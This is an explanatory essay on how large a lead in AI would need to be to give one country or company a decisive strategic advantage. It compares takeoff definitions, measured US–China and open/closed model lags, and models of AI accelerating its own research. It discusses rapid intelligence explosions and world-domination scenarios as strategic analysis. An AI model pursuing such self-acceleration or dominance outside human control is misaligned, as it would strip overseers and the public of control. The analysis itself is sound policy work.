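# How many months of lead in AI would be decisive, and at what takeoff speed

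## What is meant by a lead, a takeoff and a decisive advantage

One country or company reaches a given level of AI ability first, and the others reach it some months later. Writers on AI strategy disagree about how much those months matter, and most of their answers are conditional. If AI systems begin to do AI research themselves and progress speeds up sharply, a three-month lead might let one country dictate terms to another. If progress stays gradual, the same lead may matter no more than a small head start in any other industry.

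In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete military dominance. He shortened this to "mere months" if there were a rapid intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace, because the leader's systems could go from roughly human level to well beyond it in that time. The two figures differ only in the pace of research they assume. Judging such a claim requires separating the length of a lead from what happens during it, and people in the debate often use terms that conflate the two.

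### Months and capabilities

The leader is the side ahead and the follower is the side behind. Either can be a state or a company, and the length of the lead depends on which are being compared. A company may be a few weeks ahead of its nearest domestic rival while its country is much further ahead of another country.

The calendar lead is how long after the leader the follower reaches a given AI capability. If the leader's system first completes a week-long research project unaided in January, and the follower's first does so in April, the calendar lead in that capability is three months. The same two sides might be level in biology and a year apart in robotics. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) makes a related argument, that AI develops along many dimensions at once and there is no single threshold at which one side has won the race. Leads still exist on that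 view, but anyone who claims one should say which capability it is in.

The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment. We can measure it in years of progress at the old pace, or in doublings of software efficiency, each of which halves the computation needed for the same result. In the earlier example, the follower matches the leader's January system in April. If research has continued at its old pace, the leader is by then three months of progress ahead. If AI systems doing research have made the leader's progress ten times faster since January, the leader is thirty months of old-pace progress ahead, though the calendar lead is still three months. The factor of ten, an invented number here, is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progresses with AI systems doing research than it would with humans alone.

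Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff might include a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whether that can happen depends largely on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which modellers express as a returns parameter, r.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough to permit complete world domination. A project could hold such an advantage without using it. Bostrom's extreme example is a nation that could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt. A country with the world's best air force would fall well short if its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

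The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and even that four-year lead may not have been decisive. Bostrom wrote only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or have been in a position to get one. Readers of his book disagreed about this in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group run by Katja Grace (2014). One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, rebuilt its stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

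### Bostrom's comparison with past technology races

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* compares how long takeoff lasts with how long the runner-up in an important technology usually trails the leader.

Bostrom starts the clock when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in general reasoning, and stops it when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days, a scheme that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes as seemingly in line with common usage. (Chapter 5 stretches "fast" to include weeks, which makes no difference to the argument.)

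To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The Soviets trailed by about 49 months in the atomic bomb and about 60 months in missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. They led in space, by four months with the first satellite and one month with the first human flight. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. He thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer match for AI, since they need no new factories, and the gap in such discoveries can be longer. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but academics published them only in 1976 and 1978. This lead of several years in a strategically useful technique did not bring Britain close to domination.

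If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other project starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

Bostrom added a refinement for this middle case that is central to today's debate. Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart if takeoff starts slowly and then accelerates. He compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and speeds down the other side. The top of the hill is what he called the crossover, the point after which the AI's own work, rather than work by outsiders, drives most of its improvement. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the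 crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead.

| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters takeoff | Six months from takeoff |
| 6 | Three months from the crossover | Enters takeoff |
| 9 | Reaches the crossover | Six months from the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches superintelligence | Three months from the crossover |
| 15 | Three months past superintelligence | Reaches the crossover |

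The leader has superintelligence three months before the follower begins its takeoff, and Bostrom held that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

If we cut the lead in his example to three months, the follower reaches the crossover in month 12, just as the leader finishes. With any shorter lead, the follower enters the final stretch while the leader is still in it. To avoid that overlap, the lead in this example must be at least as long as the final stretch, which is three months. If every stage took ten times longer, takeoff would last ten years and the final stretch thirty months. A three-month lead would then be too short to prevent the overlap, because the follower would have covered twenty-seven of those thirty months when the leader finished.

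The stage lengths are Bostrom's illustration, not measurements. The argument also treats the lag as fixed, although followers can shorten it by copying the leader. Bostrom acknowledged that Soviet and other latecomers often had help from espionage and published work, and that merely knowing a thing can be done makes it easier to do. He added that a follower who drops too far behind may be unable to use what the leader has found. The spread of a technology to rivals, or through an economy, is called diffusion, and writers differ a good deal on how strong it would be. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a hoarded lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough even without a sudden jump, but later wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake.

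### How slow is a slow takeoff?

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would transform the economy faster than anything people now alive have seen. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes more than twenty years. Bostrom's scheme classes a change on the four-year timescale as moderate, so the claim that a short lead will not matter in a slow takeoff is ambiguous unless "slow" is defined.

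The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, weaker AI systems change the world before stronger ones exist, so events may well move sooner than in a sharp one. A smooth takeoff can still be fast, and its speed determines how much AI capability improves in three months. In a smooth takeoff, the leader would face rivals who already have AI nearly as good, rather than the unprepared world of 2018. Christiano drew roughly this conclusion in the discussion that Grace ran. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

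Definitions of takeoff also differ in what they time. Christiano timed economic output. Tom Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, timed AI's capabilities instead, measuring how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish the two as capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. This matters for the value of a lead because an AI that can break into military networks could alter the balance of power before it shows up in growth statistics, whereas better factory designs are of limited use until someone builds the factories.

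### Three kinds of advantage

People who agree on the length of the lead and the pace of research may still have different ideas of what the lead would win. Situational Awareness describes three different things a lead could win in a single chapter.

One meaning of a decisive advantage is military victory, the ability to defeat a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, with losses the leader will accept. This comes closest to what Bostrom meant.

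A decisive advantage can also be economic. Aschenbrenner expected that AI and robots could push growth into the tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf the follower's. RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It modelled the conditions under which competing blocs converge and those under which the gap grows irreversibly. A sudden takeoff is one route to an irreversible gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary by the RAND report's author, describes another, which does not require AI to improve itself. Wide deployment produces real-world data, the data improve the models, and better models lead to wider deployment.

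A team can have economic strength without military strength, or the reverse. Participants in the 2014 reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them thought the estimate was too high, since the team would only have to overcome the world's armies, or could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a firm that grew dominant by producing things was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

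The third benefit of a lead is that the leader can slow down at a dangerous moment and still be ahead afterwards. Aschenbrenner called this "cashing in" part of the lead, and gave the example of a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the systems are safe. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. This use competes with the other two, because a leader who uses six months of lead on safety can't also use them to develop weapons or build factories. The lead required also depends on the use, since three months is enough for a three-month pause, whatever the pace of research, but far too short to build an industry.

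### What a judge of the claim has to settle

Whether a given number of months would be decisive depends on six questions, each of which needs an answer to the ones before it.

1. How long is the lead? The answer should name the two sides and the capability, and should count the leader's unreleased systems if it can.
2. How fast does research run once AI does much of it, and does the speed-up grow or fade?
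3. How large does the capability gap become? The lead and the speed-up together determine this, and the gap may be widest only for a short time.
4. What does the gap buy? Better AI has to become working weapons, output or safety before it changes anything, and some of those take much longer than others.
5. How long does it last? Parker Whitfill, in his *Quick takes*, pointed out that a follower able to use the leader's newest model might train the next one with it, having skipped much of the research bill.
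6. How does the rival react? A follower that expects to lose everything in a few months has reason to steal, sabotage, bargain or attack before the months are up, and a leader who knows this may never get to use the whole of its lead.

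## Measuring how many months one side is ahead

Estimates from 2026 put China two to nine months behind the United States in AI. Much of the spread comes from what people compare. Some test models' general ability and others only their hacking ability, some compare companies and others countries, and a few count chips instead of testing models.

### Matching dates

The most common way to measure a lead is to take a score the follower has just reached, find the first day the leader had a model that scored as high, and count the days between. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's service.

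Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. The first public closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, and Raschka put the lag that day at 93 days, or about three months.

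The 64-day figure is the calendar lead at a score of 337. The 93-day figure is how long ago closed models first reached the performance of today's best open-weight model, and it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The measured lag is therefore shorter just after a big release by the follower than just before its next one.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of date and index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that people could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, which would cut the lag to 52 days. On a different Artificial Analysis scale, Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, so the lag would be counted from the release of Opus 5.5.

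Kimi's 64-day lag is also at the low end of those recorded. When their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

### Combining many tests

Evaluators combine many tests into one scale because a model may be unusually good at one test, and old tests stop separating models once every good model scores near 100%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly. If model i has ability θᵢ and question j has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty.

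CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, weighting cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It then looks for the American model that the Chinese one matches. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so CAISI put it about eight months behind. The strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

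Epoch AI, a research group, has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines several dozen tests into a score, which is 150 for GPT-5. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The average includes the long waits between Chinese releases, so it tends to be higher than lags measured on release day.

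Points on an index do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI separately calculated that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The top score probably rose faster than its trend in early 2026. If so, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows.

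### Estimates from officials and companies

The best-known official estimate came from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said on 10 June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind the US (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House later explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

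Sacks had already given the same range soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that time he explained it. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he called R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. This compares the release dates of only one pair of models, and it agrees with Raschka's 130 days for R1, so the official estimate adds little independent evidence. PolitiFact was still quoting the range in January 2026, after newer models had replaced both. By mid-2026, Sacks was saying six to nine months, according to the newsletter Market Briefs.

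Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, put American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Kyle Chan had given a congressional committee a similar estimate in April, "several months or more".

A narrow lead helped Sacks and Anthropic each argue for a policy they favored. Sacks cited it as a reason to avoid heavy regulation, and Anthropic cited it as a reason to tighten chip controls, which the company hopes could stretch the lead to 12 to 24 months. Their numbers may still be right, but neither published a calculation that others could check.

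### Counting chips

The American lead is much larger when measured by the computing power each side has for training and running AI. Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest, and Cottier and Bye expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028 (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026).

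Converting these ratios into months requires an assumption about growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, roughly a sevenfold difference, and that new capacity was doubling every nine months. A sevenfold difference is just under three doublings, so by a rough estimate China has the computing power that the United States had a little over two years ago.

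Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though Chinese labs have less computing power. The labs have made up some of the difference with talent and some by training on the outputs of American models. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to how good today's models are. It may be a better guide to how fast each side could do research once AI does most of it, since the AI systems doing the research will need chips to run on.

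### The figures side by side

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and best public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months |
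| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American public models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | American and Chinese models | At least several months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | American and Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average |

Barry's figure, also from Epoch AI, is for GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. It is about twice Raschka's, although the two figures appeared less than two months apart. They measure different skills, and a different open-weight model was best on each.

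### One model can have several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of a website. The release cast doubt on the view that China was six to 12 months behind the US.

A week later, British and American government testers published cybersecurity results for Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can get, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In the same month, Kimi K3 was ahead in one skill,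 far behind in another, and 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

The lag also seems to depend on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short, specific hacking tasks, the model matched closed models from four months earlier. On long attacks that it had to plan and carry out alone, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests and could not tell whether the model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or persistence. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

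### Models tuned to the tests

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train a model towards well-known tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months older. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it lagged by eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad.

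V4 and GPT-5.5 both got 96% on a 2024 university-run mathematics contest, but on CAISI's private software test, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

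Easy tests can also make a long lag look like a tie. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. CAISI published its eight-month estimate less than three weeks later. Both can be true, since a small difference in scores may still take months to close.

### Models the public has not seen

Date matching starts the clock when a model comes out, but a lab has the model before that. Raschka warned that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back:

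true lead = measured lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30. (Both delays are invented.) The measured lag is 64 days, but the true lead would be 124. If both companies had waited equally long, the two figures would match.

The delays are not always equal. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected partners. An index of public models leaves out such a system. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had its model before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates the gap.

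### Whose lead is it?

Many of the figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but readers often take them as comparisons of China with the United States. This was fairly safe until the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the two gaps were closely similar, since nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the best American ones were closed. It is less safe now because, as Anthropic observed in May 2026, Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary. If the best Chinese model is closed, a figure for open-weight models will overstate the American lead.

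Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place among American companies' models on Epoch's index in late October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's best model was level with Fable 5.1, which was then less than two months old. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a measurable lead over the other, although both were ahead of every Chinese company. If either had paused for three months, it could have lost its place even if the United States had kept its lead over China.

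A government may also be further behind than its own companies. Kahl and Mitre point out in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that American national security agencies do not get early access to the newest models and are slow to buy them. If a country's companies are six months ahead, but its army gets each model six months after it is finished while the rival's army gets its models immediately, the first army has no lead.

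### The lead in automating AI research

The lead that matters for the claim that a few months could be decisive is the time between when AI starts to sharply speed up the leader's research and when it does the same for the follower. No current metric measures this gap.

Of the work AI researchers do, published tests best cover software engineering. Researchers also have to choose what to try, run experiments that last for days, and judge whether an improvement is real. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and publishing work and concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart). Running such tests on both countries' best models would be more useful than another coding score, but would still miss models that labs use only internally.

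Even a good test of the models would not be enough to measure the lag, because the pace of a lab's research also depends on how many copies of a model and how many experiments it can run. With equally good models, a lab with a seventh of the chips could run about a seventh as many copies to do research. Measuring the lag properly would require knowing how much AI speeds up research at the labs on both sides, month by month.

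The lag in automating research could differ from the lag in test scores. China's shortage of chips suggests it is longer, as does AISI's result on long tasks, if that result holds outside hacking. It could be shorter if the follower puts AI to work in its own laboratories faster than the leader does.

The research speed-up multiplies any error in measuring this lag. For example, two followers could each be three months behind the leader on every public index, but one might automate its research three months after the leader does, while the other, short of chips, takes a year. The indices would show no difference between them on the day the leader's research began to speed up, though the second would then fall much further behind.

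## Estimating how fast AI could speed up its own development

Nobody can measure the research speed-up in advance, so estimates come from models of a feedback loop fitted to past progress in algorithms and, more recently, from figures that AI companies publish about their own research.

### The software loop

AI companies improve their systems by using more chips and by finding better software, which here includes training algorithms, data, model designs and the tools around a model. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing as soon as AI could do every task in AI research.

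The AI systems would find a better algorithm, and their developer could then run more copies of them, or more capable ones, on the same chips. This stronger workforce would find the next improvement sooner. But improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy ones first, and this works against the feedback loop.

A toy model in the report shows how progress can speed up or slow down, depending on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.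 If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Real software would reach physical limits long before that.

### When progress accelerates

The returns parameter r, which quantifies this contest, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research ever done in the field) doubles. Software has doubled when it raises the AI workforce's research output as much as running twice as many copies would.

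If S is the level of software and Q is cumulative research, S grows in proportion to Q^r. To double S, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so it does any given amount of research in half the time. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

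times as long as the last. When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and progress is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
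| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings is about a thousandfold improvement. The differences between the rows are enormous, but most of the gap builds up in the later doublings. The first five take just under ten months if r is 0.7 and about two and a half months if r is 3. The value of a lead of a few months depends about as much on the length of the first doubling as on r.

Progress can therefore be very fast for a while even when it is slowing down. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year then brings about five years of progress at the 2025 pace, the second year about one and a half, and the third about one.

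The formula assumes that ten researchers achieve in one month what one achieves in ten. In practice they duplicate work and get in each other's way, which would bring every row of the table closer to the row for r = 1. r also can't stay above 1 forever, since there must be a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson think that limit is far off. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, that alone would cut the computation needed for training almost a hundredfold.

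*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold of 1. In its model, AI development can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without crossing it, so the pace of progress is an unreliable sign of takeoff.

### Loops that run through chips

AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips, or by running chip factories and the machines inside them. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate feedback loops that could take off even if the software loop died out.

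Chips have a better record than software on r alone. Davidson's earlier work estimated r at about 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022, meaning that the cost of computing power halved five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The true figure may be lower, because practice and scale also make factories cheaper. But a new algorithm can be used the day someone finds it, while a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the chip loops to start more gradually, though they could become very fast later.

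A lead of a few months is therefore most likely to matter through the software loop. Davidson and colleagues also expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, while an explosion that involves the whole chip industry would spread power across many of them.

### How high r might be

We can estimate r before AI does any research by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative research effort doubles every eighteen, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort, so r is 2.

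Eth and Davidson relied mostly on work by Epoch AI, which measured research by the number of people publishing in a field. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. A cruder estimate, which compared algorithms in general with the number of American programmers, was about 4. Eth and Davidson advised readers to take that one "with an especially large grain of salt".

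These numbers mostly measure how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed result. They leave out improvements made after the main training run, and new abilities that no earlier system had with any amount of compute. Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify up to doubling r, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the historical progress while their supply of chips was growing. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to slow it down.

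The weakest part of these estimates is probably the measure of research effort. Counting authors gives a first-year student the same weight as the inventor of a major technique. The estimates also mostly cover the computing power needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends at least as much on the computing power needed to run it. Both fell at nearly the same rate in image recognition, but there is less evidence for language models.

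Eth and Davidson based their estimate of the initial speed on language models, whose efficiency they thought was doubling about every six months. The chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach the millions within a few years. They roughly estimated that such a workforce would cut the doubling time to a month or two, making research three to six times as fast. The first automated researchers might contribute much less. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

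In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought, used these guesses in a simulation. For each run, they randomly drew an initial speed-up from 2 to 32, a starting value of r from 0.4 to 3.6, and a distance to the limits of software. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress happened in less than one year. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined.

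The 60% is consistent with the earlier 30% to 60%, because a large initial speed-up can compress three years of progress into one even if r is below 1. All three inputs are guesses, and the estimate of software's limits is the least certain. For that estimate, Davidson asked various people how far AI might surpass the brain's efficiency, and he called their answers especially speculative. Readers objected that his range was too narrow, and he agreed the criticism was fair. A wider range would make the most dramatic outcomes more likely.

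### A decade of progress in a year

The best-known estimate comes from the intelligence explosion chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency was improving by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year, so a decade of progress would be five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain.

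Aschenbrenner thought there would be more than enough automated researchers to speed up AI research. He calculated that the chips of about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who would never sleep and would soon think many times faster than people. This would be roughly a million times the effort then going into algorithms at the leading labs. He expected only a tenfold speedup from this increase, mainly because computing power for experiments would be scarce.

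His forecast is closer to Davidson and Houlden's results than it looks, because he counted only progress in algorithms and they also counted chips. If algorithms supply about half of overall progress, a decade of algorithmic progress is worth about five years of overall progress. In the Forethought simulation, the chance of fitting five years of overall progress into one would be somewhere between 20% and 60%. On those numbers, a decade of algorithmic progress in a year is a reasonable scenario to plan for, but too uncertain for a strategy to depend on.

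### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection to all these estimates is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might not get much more done than a thousand people.

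How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, the amount of computing power stays fixed, and the number of automated researchers grows without limit. In the standard model, if σ is below 1, research can never run faster than

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its original speed. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a doubling. If σ is 0.8, it is a factor of 16. At 1 or above there is no ceiling at all. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up would need σ to be at least 0.77 or so, and a fairly small error in σ makes the difference between a modest speed-up and a historic one.

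Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two contradictory answers. When they measured computing power in raw terms, σ was about 2.6, which means that labour replaces computing power easily. When they measured it relative to the size of the largest models, on the view that useful experiments have to grow with those models, σ was near zero. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which presents a general model of the loop and describes these results as inconclusive.

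So the key question is whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson gave several reasons to think they might be. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them over time. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

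They also noted that this could fail. Once the best model is a hypothetical GPT-12, experiments on something the size of GPT-3 may teach researchers nothing, and they may need to train a GPT-10 each time. Past progress in algorithms may also overstate how fast software can improve without more chips, because each new generation of chips let researchers try ideas at a new scale, where there were easy discoveries to make. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase of training, grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. If software progress has depended on growth in chips to that extent, r with a fixed supply of chips belongs towards the lower end of Eth and Davidson's range.

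AI companies could narrow the range themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Training time is a separate constraint, because training a leading model can take months however large the workforce that designed it. Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they all fit into eight. But gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so progress accelerates less. Davidson estimated that retraining would stretch the time from the first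 fully automated research to superhuman AI by a factor of one to three. Tripling that time would matter a good deal to a follower a few months behind.

### A test of whether the loop sustains itself

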